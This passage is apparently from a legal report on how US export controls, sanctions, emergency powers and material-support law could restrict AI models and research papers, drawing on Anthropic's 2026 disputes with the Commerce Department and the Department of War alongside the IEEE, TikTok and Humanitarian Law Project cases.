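Under the existing rules, sending a prompt and reading the answer is not an export of the model, though a particular answer may sometimes be an export of technology. The order had a fairly sound basis only for Anthropic's foreign employees, and only if they could see the weights or code.

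### Why no court decided

BIS does not publish is-informed letters, so for four days after Anthropic shut the models down, lawyers had to guess which laws the government had used. *Just Security* assumed that the order rested on powers to restrict weapons of mass destruction, the usual basis for such letters. A customer like Legion gets no notice and may never learn the grounds unless the recipient or a journalist reveals them.

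Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court can normally set aside a federal agency's decision because it is arbitrary, poorly explained or beyond the agency's powers. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on judicial review and its requirement of public comment. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that officials acted entirely outside their authority (an *ultra vires* claim).

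*Ultra vires* claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases where an agency both exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. Legion claimed that the order went beyond both the 2018 Act and emergency economic law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Nothing in the 2018 Act specifically forbids BIS from treating remote use as an export, so Legion could have lost even with the better reading of the statute. Emergency economic law does contain a specific prohibition, the informational materials exemption, but Lutnick had not relied on that law.

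A First Amendment claim would have avoided this obstacle. If a court accepted Mark and Scher's view that a model's answers are the user's speech, it could ask why users had to wait for a licence under a process with no deadline or stated criteria. Judge Fletcher had objected to similar defects in the encryption rules. The government would have replied that it was regulating a tool for attacking computers and had no interest in what Legion's programmers wrote with it.

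Anthropic had the most direct interest in suing, but it also had strong reasons to negotiate. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and it was losing customers every day the models were offline. A lawsuit could have taken months, while talks brought both models back in under three weeks. The company was willing to sue the government in general, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another matter. During Legion's lawsuit, Anthropic told reporters that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the dispute.

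The settlement gave Anthropic further reason to stay on good terms. Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded three commitments by the company:

- to detect and address security risks
- to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models
- to report malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

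The threat may influence companies that never receive a letter. President Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up the voluntary review of advanced models, disclaims any mandatory licensing. But when a congressman asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that any company ignoring the review now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting its models, which makes the review hard to call fully voluntary.

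### The gap in the law on remote access

Some members of Congress had already tried to give BIS clearer power over remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the bill was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the order.

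Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has, and a vote in one chamber cannot change what an earlier Congress enacted. BIS's three advisory opinions are better evidence. Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to show that the model was an item subject to the EAR and that BIS had lawful grounds to control it.

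In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its own rule on remote access to computing power. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from evading chip controls by renting machines in other countries. Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the customer's parent company is based there.

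Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting its machines between buildings. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

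BIS attached the licence to the chips, which let it avoid the question raised by the Anthropic order of whether remote use is an export. A chip crosses a border, so BIS can regulate its export according to how people will use it later. The rule does not resolve the question for AI models. When Anthropic answers a Canadian's question from a server in the United States, no chip leaves the country, so the legal position of that answer is the same as it was in June.

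### What a letter could do to a paper

The method works well against a service. Anthropic kept both models on machines it controlled, so it alone could cut off hundreds of millions of people in an evening and restore their access later. No single company can cut off access to a research paper once other people have copies.

The law is also much less favourable. Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR, and the 2018 Act has the department impose its emerging technology controls through the same regulations. Those regulations exclude published technology and manuscripts that authors send to colleagues intending to publish them. An is-informed letter from BIS to the laboratory would not bring the example preprint back within the rules. BIS would first have to amend the exclusion for published material, and a court would probably treat a licence requirement for a paper as a prior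 restraint.

A letter could work if the laboratory meant to keep the training method secret. BIS could use it to require a licence before the laboratory explained the method to its foreign co-author, even though general training methods are not on the control list. BIS would still need lawful grounds, such as a risk that the method would reach a foreign military intelligence service. It would not need to interpret "release" more broadly than usual, since a full explanation clearly reveals the technology.

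The legal status of downloadable weights is less certain than that of a paper. Weights are published once a developer posts them without restrictions, but BIS might send its letter the day before and argue that they are still subject to the EAR until release. The developer could answer that BIS wrote special exceptions to keep encryption software and gun files under control after publication, and would not have needed them if it could already require a license for posting. The developer's argument seems better, but anyone who relied on it would risk criminal penalties on a point that no court has decided.

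The same risk might delay the preprint. Few laboratories would post a paper the day after the commerce secretary sent them a letter threatening prosecution, even if their lawyers thought the letter invalid. Most would probably ask for a meeting first, as Anthropic did.

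## The publishers' dispute over sanctions: emergency powers and exempt information

The Commerce Department's export rules do not cover published papers, but the Treasury Department also restricts dealings with people in countries such as Iran and Cuba through economic sanctions. In 2003 the Treasury told an engineering society that American editors needed a licence to correct papers by authors in Iran. Publishers sued, relying on a clause that forbids the president to use emergency economic powers to restrict trade in information. The same clause would protect most finished AI papers, but it gives less protection to people who are still writing them.

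### Editing as a service to Iran

The society was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many technical journals. Its trouble began in the summer of 2001, when a bank flagged a transaction with an institution in Iran, according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling*. IEEE then spent more than two years negotiating with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions.

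On September 30, 2003, OFAC ruled that a journal could print an Iranian manuscript as it arrived, but that an editor who improved it would be performing a service for someone in Iran, which the sanctions prohibited. In the ruling letter, which Suber (2003) obtained from an anonymous source and quotes, OFAC warned that reordering sentences or correcting grammar could produce "a substantively altered or enhanced product". The American Historical Association describes OFAC's distinction as one between "works in being" and "works in progress".

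OFAC (2004) gave up most of this position in a second letter to IEEE on April 2, 2004, which also covered Cuba, Libya and Sudan. OFAC said that peer review needed no licence, because reviewers only advise and the author decides what to change. Copy editing needed none either, because a journal can't publish without it. But OFAC still held that an American scholar would be exporting a prohibited service by working so closely with an author in a sanctioned country that the two became co-authors, or something equivalent.

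Physics Today's *US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers* reports that a senior OFAC official said the ruling would apply to similar publishers. Others doubted this because OFAC had approved one society's procedures in detail and other journals edit differently. PEN America, the writers' organisation, objected that the statute does not limit the exemption to finished works. Representative Howard Berman, who had written the exemption, called OFAC's interpretation "narrow and misguided".

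Three publishers' and writers' associations and the publisher Arcade sued on September 27, 2004. *Publishers Sue US Treasury* (Feder, 2004) reports that *Mathematical Geology* had already cancelled a paper on earthquake prediction by Iranian geologists. The Iranian lawyer Shirin Ebadi, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize a year earlier, brought a second suit because she wanted to publish her memoirs in the United States.

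That December OFAC issued a general licence, a standing permission that anyone may use without applying. OFAC's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, and Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2004) lets Americans commission, edit and collaborate on written publications with people in those countries. It excludes work with their governments, but academic and research institutions do not count as government. It also excludes software development and technology specifically under export control. Both lawsuits ended in 2007, on terms that AUPresses' *The OFAC Lawsuit* calls favourable to the publishers.

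The publishers now had permission to do nearly everything they wanted, but they had not won the argument about the statute. CAUT's *U.S. drops publishing rule* reports that Marc Brodsky, one of their leaders, welcomed the change by declaring that American publishers do not have to ask their government for permission to publish. But a general licence is still permission, which OFAC can amend or withdraw, whereas OFAC has no power over an activity that the statute itself exempts.

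OFAC issued new guidance in 2016. Export Law Blog's *OFAC Guidance To Publishers* (2016) concedes that the guidance widened the general licences but calls the theory that editing is a service "dubious". According to TURBOFAC, a research service on sanctions law, the guidance appears to restore part of the narrow 2003 view of the exemption. Editors today are therefore fairly safe in practice, though this is partly because OFAC chooses to allow their work.

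### The Emergency Economic Powers Act

The Iran sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. (Those on Cuba rest on an older wartime statute with a matching exemption.) The 1977 Act works in three steps:

1. The president identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.
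2. The president declares a national emergency over that threat.
3. The president, or an agency acting for the president, may then block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

The first two steps restrain a president very little. Dozens of these emergencies are still in force, including one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago. The third step is broad because "any interest" can mean a part share or a contractual right. For the example preprint, the government could argue that the foreign co-author's share of the copyright is enough.

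A person who wilfully violates the Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Without proving intent, the Treasury can also impose a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A journal considering an Iranian paper would have reason to be cautious even if its lawyers thought OFAC was wrong.

### What the tariff decision changes

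In 2025 President Trump used the Act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act gave him no such power. The government had relied on the Act's words "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax, and that Congress speaks plainly when it delegates the power to impose tariffs.

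That reasoning would not by itself defeat an order against AI exports. The Act lets a president "prohibit" an "exportation", so the government would not have to read a word as broadly as it did with tariffs. Roberts treated bans on particular imports and transactions as normal uses of the Act, and the Court declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

A more general part of Roberts's opinion might help an AI laboratory. He applied the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency laws or tariffs that affect foreign affairs. But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part. Three other justices in the majority thought ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and Roberts relied heavily on the Constitution's grant of the taxing power to Congress. An order that cut off one Chinese company from American models would not raise the same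 doubts about the president's authority. If a president used the Act to set up a licensing system for American AI research in general, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably ask where Congress had authorized it.

A legally doubtful order can also remain in force until the last appeal is decided. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their rulings during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

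### The exemption, clause by clause

Customs officers seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and the Treasury restricted how Americans could pay for materials from Cuba. Congress responded in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which exempted "information or informational materials" from the president's emergency powers.

The president may not "directly or indirectly" regulate or prohibit the import or export of information. A ban on paying for Cuban books would therefore be unlawful, just as a ban on the books would be.

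**"Whether commercial or otherwise."** A company that sells information has the same protection as a scholar who gives it away.

In 1994, Congress added the words "regardless of format or medium of transmission" to the exemption. It also added compact discs and CD-ROMs to the exemption's non-exhaustive list, which already included publications, films and photographs. In the conference report explaining the final text, the two chambers stated that no embargo may restrict information that the First Amendment protects. Courts disagree about how much weight such reports deserve, but this one makes the dispute over whether code is speech relevant to the exemption.

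The Treasury's regulations do not exempt materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, or substantive changes to existing materials. PEN America is right that the statute contains no such limit. The Treasury can answer that Congress protected the import and export of materials, and that hiring someone to produce them is a different transaction.

In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit accepted the Treasury's limit and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer whose dealings with Iranian companies included supplying software. The court deferred to the agency's interpretation, as judges then did when a statute was ambiguous, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. A court outside the Third Circuit could now reach its own view, and the statute's wording gives publishers a good argument against the limit.

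Congress did not exempt exports that are already controlled for national security or to promote policy on nonproliferation or terrorism, nor acts that the espionage laws forbid. In its April 2004 letter, OFAC described the exception for controlled exports broadly, as covering any information that needs a licence under the EAR. The exemption therefore depends on the EAR's own exclusions for publication and research. If BIS narrowed them, the government could argue that the newly controlled information had also lost its protection under emergency law.

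In a case over sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the U.S. government also cited the exemption in its own defence, as one reason the plaintiffs faced no credible threat of prosecution (*Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

### TikTok and the meaning of "indirectly"

The exemption's most important test came in 2020. President Trump had declared the Chinese-owned video app TikTok a threat, saying China might use it to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. In September the Commerce Department announced that it would bar app stores from distributing TikTok and, from November, bar American companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic. The department maintained that it was regulating only dealings between businesses and that users could still exchange whatever they liked.

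Three people who earned money from their TikTok videos sued in Philadelphia. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked the TikTok ban on October 30. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021) reports that she found the videos "expressive and informative", and therefore similar to the films and artworks that the statute lists. She also considered that the ban would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with each other and with over 600 million users abroad. Beetlestone accepted that a rule may burden information too slightly to count as regulating it, but she thought this ban's burden was far greater.

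Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the same result in a suit brought by TikTok itself. In September 2020 he blocked the app-store ban a few hours before it was due to take effect, and on December 7, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, he extended the order to the remaining prohibitions. Nichols gave more weight to the government's purpose. The government wanted to stop data from going to China, and it had itself defined that data as including text, images, video and audio. It also wanted to keep propaganda out of the United States. Both aims concerned the export or import of information.

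Beetlestone also rejected the claim that courts could not review the ban. A president's order is not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Commerce Department's list was, and the emergency statute does not expressly bar review. A laboratory would therefore find it easier to challenge an agency acting under the emergency statute than one acting under the 2018 export control statute, which Congress largely exempted from such lawsuits.

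These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, and they bind no other court. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the order in June 2021 before any appeals court ruled. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok, to which the exemption did not apply, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

### Papers, code, weights and answers

A finished preprint is the easiest case. It is a publication, and under the 1994 amendment it does not matter whether the authors post it on a server or mail it. An order to keep the paper from foreign readers would fail under either judge's approach, because both its purpose and its effect would be to stop the export of information. An order denying a foreign laboratory the use of American data centres might also slow some papers, but a court could well call that effect tangential.

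A public code repository has nearly as strong a claim to exemption. Published source code is mostly outside the EAR, so the export control exception would not usually apply, and the conference report covers information of every type. Work on the repository is less clearly protected, because a maintainer who rewrites a contribution from Iran is helping to create something new, and OFAC's publishing licence excludes software. Downloading the existing code does not raise this problem.

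It is harder to say whether the exemption covers model weights. The statute covers "any information", and a developer could quote BIS, which classified weights as technology and defines technology as a kind of information. The government would reply that everything on the statute's list is something a person reads, watches or listens to, whereas people download weights to run them. If a court followed the conference report, the result would depend on whether the First Amendment covers weights, which no court has decided. Closed weights are subject to the EAR, so on OFAC's broad reading of the exception they would lose any exemption as soon as BIS told the company it needed a licence.

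Legion LegalTech raised the question of access in its lawsuit over the June 2026 order, arguing that Anthropic's model and its outputs were informational materials. Harvard Law Review considers this argument tenable, and the *Marland* ruling gives it some support. If a ban on hosting TikTok indirectly regulated the videos, a ban on access to a model indirectly regulates the text customers would have received from it.

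But the TikTok videos already existed, and people had made them to communicate with other people. A model's answer does not exist until the customer asks for it, so it fails the Treasury's test for finished works. The Treasury also treats some remote computing as a service, and its sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud-based services. Legion's argument is stronger for the text of an answer than for a continuing right to use the model, which is what Legion had lost.

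Legion also had to connect the argument to Lutnick's letter, which did not invoke emergency powers. The EAR cite the emergency statute as one source of their authority, as BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* shows, and for years they depended on it because an older export law had lapsed. But they have had their own statute since 2018, so a court would probably have held that the exemption did not limit the letter.

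*Harvard Law Review* argues that emergency powers would have been an even weaker basis for the order than the export rules, partly because of the exemption. The existing emergency declaration on information technology is also a poor fit because it was written to keep foreign products out of the United States.

### The preprint with a co-author in Canada, then in Iran

Suppose first that the foreign co-author lives in Canada. No sanctions apply there, so the president would have to declare a new emergency or extend an old one. The government would have to explain why a method invented in an American laboratory was a threat from abroad, presumably by pointing to foreign governments that might use it. Judges seldom question such findings, but the order would still fail because the exemption covers exports to "any country" and the paper already exists.

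The president could do more to restrict a paper that has not yet been written. An order might forbid Americans to provide research services to foreign AI laboratories, without mentioning publications. If the Treasury's distinction is valid, work that has not yet produced a manuscript would fall outside the exemption. The 2004 publishing licence would not protect that work either, because it covers only the sanctions programmes it names. A laboratory challenging the order would have to argue that the Treasury has misread the statute, or that Congress never clearly gave the president control over scientific collaboration with friendly countries.

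If the co-author works at a university in Tehran, the laboratory may still post the finished preprint. OFAC's April 2004 letter allows an American journal to review and edit a paper by an author with whom other dealings are prohibited. Writing the paper together is also lawful, because the general licence permits Americans to collaborate on written publications and does not treat a university as part of the Iranian government. The licence would not cover a co-author employed by the defence ministry.

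The experiments are the main legal risk. A paper on a training method usually depends on code that implements the method, and the general licence does not authorise software development. If the American and Iranian authors wrote the training code together, the Americans may have exported a prohibited service before they began writing the paper. Technical notes sent to Iran before the laboratory decided to publish might also have needed a licence under the EAR. The laboratory should therefore apply to OFAC for a specific licence before the joint work begins. If the laboratory does not have one, the government could fine or prosecute the American authors over how they produced the paper, although it could not use the sanctions to take the paper down.

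## Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project: how far courts defer on national security

Sanctions can prohibit providing services, including some expert help, to people in certain countries. A criminal statute places a similar ban on services to groups the State Department lists as foreign terrorist organisations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ban as applied to people who wanted to teach such groups only peaceful skills. The decision is the government's best precedent for restricting what AI researchers tell foreigners, because the Court accepted a limit on teaching specialised knowledge without proof that the lessons would hurt anyone.

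### Lessons in petitioning the United Nations

The Humanitarian Law Project was a human rights group led by Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge. It wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had fought the Turkish state since the 1980s, to settle disputes through international law and to petition the United Nations. Other plaintiffs hoped to help the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, negotiate a peace agreement and apply for aid after the 2004 tsunami. The State Department had listed both groups as foreign terrorist organizations in 1997. The plaintiffs sued the following year, before anyone had charged them with a crime.

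The statute forbids anyone to knowingly give a listed group "material support or resources". These include money and weapons, but also:

- training, defined as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge"
- expert advice or assistance, meaning advice derived from "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge"
- personnel, meaning people who work under the group's direction or control
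- services of any other kind

The maximum prison sentence was 15 years at the time and is now 20. The defendant must know that the group is on the list or that it engages in terrorism. The Court refused to require proof that the defendant meant to further the group's illegal activities (JURIST, *Supreme Court upholds law criminalizing material support for terror organizations*, 2010).

### Why peaceful advice could still be a crime

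Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices. The government had argued that the law regulated conduct, so it faced only intermediate scrutiny. Roberts disagreed because the plaintiffs wanted to speak to the two groups, and the law allowed or forbade this depending on what they said. He applied a more demanding test, though he did not call it strict scrutiny.

The government still won. PBS's *Supreme Court says anti terror support law constitutional* quotes Roberts's two main reasons, which were that outside help frees a group's own resources for violence and that it lends the group legitimacy, making it easier to recruit members and raise money. Roberts added that American help for the PKK could damage relations with Turkey, an ally, and that the PKK might misuse the lessons, such as by opening peace talks to gain time after a military defeat.

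The evidence for these claims was general. Congress had found in 1996 that foreign terrorist groups are so tainted by their crimes that any contribution helps them commit more, and a State Department official supported this view in a sworn statement. Nobody showed that a lesson in international law had ever contributed to an attack. Roberts answered that a government trying to prevent harm in foreign affairs does not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before judges give weight to its conclusions. He thought judges were poorly placed to second-guess such predictions.

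That standard is much easier to meet than the one for an injunction against publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Brennan had objected to claims that disclosure "could" do harm, but Roberts accepted similar claims here. The material support law, however, punishes people after a trial and does not require anyone to submit a text to a censor, so the Court did not need to apply the presumption against prior restraint.

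Roberts also limited the ruling. The law covers help given to a listed group or in coordination with it, but people remain free to praise the PKK or argue its case on their own. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Law Banning Even Peaceful Support for Terrorist Groups* quotes him as saying the Court "in no way" suggested that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the government showed that the speech benefited terrorists. The Court also did not suggest that Congress could apply the same ban to support for domestic groups.

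Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor. He would have read the statute to punish speech only when the speaker knows or intends that it will assist terrorism. He argued that a group can spend donated money on guns but has no obvious way to use a lesson in petitioning the United Nations for violence. He also thought the argument about legitimacy had no natural stopping point, since an independent newspaper article can lend a group legitimacy too.

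Breyer was right that legitimacy alone cannot explain the line the majority drew. Coordination explains it better, because a group can ask a cooperating teacher for whatever it currently needs but does not guide what an independent author says. Breyer accepted that judges should respect officials' expertise, but he wanted to see facts to which the officials had applied it.

### Could Congress ban technical help for foreign rivals?

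If Congress forbade Americans to teach AI training methods to laboratories that work for the Chinese military, the government could make a strong argument for the ban from *Humanitarian Law Project*. The statute in that case treated technical knowledge as a form of support, and the Court upheld it even when applied to knowledge with no military use. A better training method would be far more useful to a hostile army than advice on international law. It could also free resources, because a laboratory that needs fewer chips to train one model can use the rest to train another.

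Roberts compared listed groups to a hostile state. Replying to Breyer, he asked whether the Constitution would have protected Americans who trained the Japanese government in peaceful dispute resolution during the Second World War. In *U.S. Supreme Court Brief Prepared by Professor Rory Little*, Little suspects that Roberts included this passage to keep Justice John Paul Stevens, who had served in naval intelligence during that war, in the majority. Six justices signed the opinion, and a government lawyer would certainly quote the comparison.

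The analogy is weaker than it looks for most foreign laboratories. The United States is not at war with China, as it once was with Japan. The State Department lists a group as a terrorist organization only after finding that it engages in terrorism and threatens American security, and the group can challenge the listing in court. A large Chinese AI company has ordinary customers and publishes research that American scientists use. Congress could hardly find that any contribution to such a company supports violence, although it might make a similar finding about a military institute.

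The example preprint differs mainly in its audience. Researchers who post a paper for everyone to read are not working for a foreign laboratory. A foreign army may also benefit, but Roberts declined to treat that kind of benefit as enough to justify restricting the speech.

The government could reply that Roberts was thinking of political advocacy and that a technical recipe deserves less protection. A federal law on bomb-making instructions suggests how far this argument might go. It punishes people who distribute such instructions intending that someone use them for a violent federal crime, or who give them to a person they know plans to use them that way. Congress did not ban the instructions outright, even though a bomb recipe has fewer innocent uses than a method for training AI models.

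Courts have not had to settle where coordination begins. Tarek Mehanna, a pharmacist from Massachusetts, translated jihadist texts and posted them online, and prosecutors argued that this was material support for al-Qaeda. He had also travelled to Yemen looking for a training camp. In 2013 the First Circuit upheld his conviction based on the trip, so it did not need to decide whether the translations were a service to the group or independent speech. A researcher who posts a method because a foreign military laboratory asked for it would raise the same question.

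### TikTok and the weight of official predictions

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court gave similar weight to the government's predictions about a foreign state. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or have it cut off from American app stores and hosting services. The government said China could use data on some 170 million American users to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies.

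The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data had nothing to do with what users said. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app in this way. The Court repeated Roberts's remark about the puzzle and held that officials could act on reasonable inferences from China's record, without showing that China had already misused TikTok's data. The Court did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. It upheld the law unanimously and stressed that the ruling was narrow.

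A law that barred companies under Chinese control from storing American model weights would resemble the TikTok law, because it would regulate who holds a technology and leave people free to discuss it. A law against teaching training methods would apply because of what the teacher said, so a court would probably use at least the more demanding test from *Humanitarian Law Project*, though it might still defer to the government. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the TikTok law was content-neutral but thought it would pass even strict scrutiny. He also welcomed the Court's refusal to consider classified evidence that TikTok had not been allowed to see, so an agency that wants to restrict AI research would be unwise to rely entirely on secret evidence.

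### The International Criminal Court sanctions

Deference has limits even when a president declares a national emergency. In February 2025 President Trump used emergency economic powers to sanction the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigations of American and Israeli personnel. Americans who provided services to Khan risked fines and prison.

Matthew Smith, who runs a human rights group, had been giving the prosecutor's office evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. He stopped, and sued with Akila Radhakrishnan, a human rights lawyer. On July 18, 2025, Judge Nancy Torresen of the federal trial court in Maine blocked the government from enforcing the order against them. She found that the order appeared to restrict substantially more speech than necessary, because it forbade any service that helped Khan, including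 work unrelated to the United States or Israel. Later that month, a federal judge in New York ruled for two law professors, Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis, who also wanted to assist the prosecutor.

Smith's help was as specialised and as closely coordinated as the help Fertig had planned. It could also have freed the prosecutor's staff to spend more time investigating Israelis, so the government could use Roberts's argument about resources. The government still lost, most likely because the International Criminal Court is not a violent organisation and Congress had never found that all help for it is dangerous. These trial court rulings protect only the people who sued, but they suggest that a judge would ask what a foreign laboratory does before accepting that every kind of help to it threatens national security.

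A ban on advising a Chinese military institute about training methods would have a good chance of being upheld under this approach. A ban on all research help to any foreign AI laboratory would resemble Trump's order more closely, because it would also cover joint work on medical models or on preventing accidents.

### Anthropic's lawsuit and the limit set by motive

Officials can also lose a national security case because of their motives. In the main recent example, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that forbade using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

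On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Each law has its own route to court, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

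In California, Anthropic argued that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. A company making this claim must show three things:

1. It engaged in protected speech.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial reason for the response.

The government must then prove it would have done the same thing anyway. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. On August 27, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

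The government said it acted because of the contract dispute and a loss of trust. Parloff (2026) describes a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* at which the government's lawyer said that an army can take apart a rifle to check it, but not an AI model, so it has to trust the company that made the model. The lawyer argued that Anthropic might build its moral views into a future model without telling anyone, and asked the court to defer to the officials responsible for military systems.

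Lin did not accept that this fear explained the government's actions. In its own risk memo, the department complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a Top Secret clearance. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

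Lin used *Humanitarian Law Project* against the government. She quoted Roberts's statement that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role" and read it to mean that officials need some articulable basis for their fears. Her ruling still let the department buy AI from another supplier. According to *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), she also did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech.

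The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached a different result on September 25, when it voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from completing government tasks. A dispute about Claude's use in a military operation had also left the department unsure whether it would work when needed. He rejected the free speech claim because the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term the department considered essential, not on the company's support for AI regulation.

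The two decisions conflict less than the results suggest. Lin reviewed a punishment that extended to agencies with no military role and to private business unrelated to defence, while Katsas reviewed one department's decision about its own suppliers. The law in the California case also concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. But the judges disagreed about the facts too. Lin thought public criticism had led the government to treat a contract dispute as a security threat, and Katsas thought the refusal was enough to justify treating it as one. Lin's account is more convincing for the government-wide ban, which went far beyond what the department needed to protect its own systems.

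Both disputes are ongoing. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing.

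A retaliation claim could help a laboratory whose paper officials want to stop. Because the claim rests on the Constitution, Congress's limits on judicial review of export decisions would not rule it out. If the laboratory behind the example preprint had attacked the administration's AI policy on television and a week later received a letter requiring a licence to share its method, the timing would support its claim. An angry post by a cabinet secretary would be stronger evidence. But officials who keep quiet about their motives are harder to sue, and the doctrine does not help a laboratory if officials honestly fear the method. Even a victory might be temporary, since a court that strikes down a retaliatory order usually leaves the government free to act again for a lawful reason.

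### Evidence against a paper and evidence against a tutorial

If the government tried to block publication of the example preprint, none of these cases would relieve it of the heavy burden of proof set in the Pentagon Papers case. A judge might defer to intelligence officials on whether a foreign army has enough chips to use the method, but would still want specific evidence about this paper.

A law that punished publication afterwards would avoid the presumption against prior restraint, but it would still restrict independent speech because of its subject. The government would need to show why a narrower law, perhaps one limited to people who intend to help an attacker, would not be enough.

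If Congress passed a suitable law, prosecuting someone for privately helping a foreign laboratory would require much less evidence. Prosecutors might need only a reasoned official finding that the laboratory works for a hostile military, and proof that the researcher knew this and taught a specific skill. They would probably not have to show that the teaching led to a particular weapon or attack. No American law now imposes such a ban on AI advice in general, but export rules do forbid Americans to support certain foreign military and intelligence activities, and some advanced chip production in China, even when they send nothing that needs a licence.

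Joint authorship could expose the American authors to prosecution even if the paper stayed online, as it could under the Iran sanctions. If the foreign co-author worked for a military institute covered by such a law, months of shared experiments and calls would count as coordinated help, and prosecutors would need only fairly general evidence of danger.

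## Stanford's heart research contract: publication limits that come with government money and access

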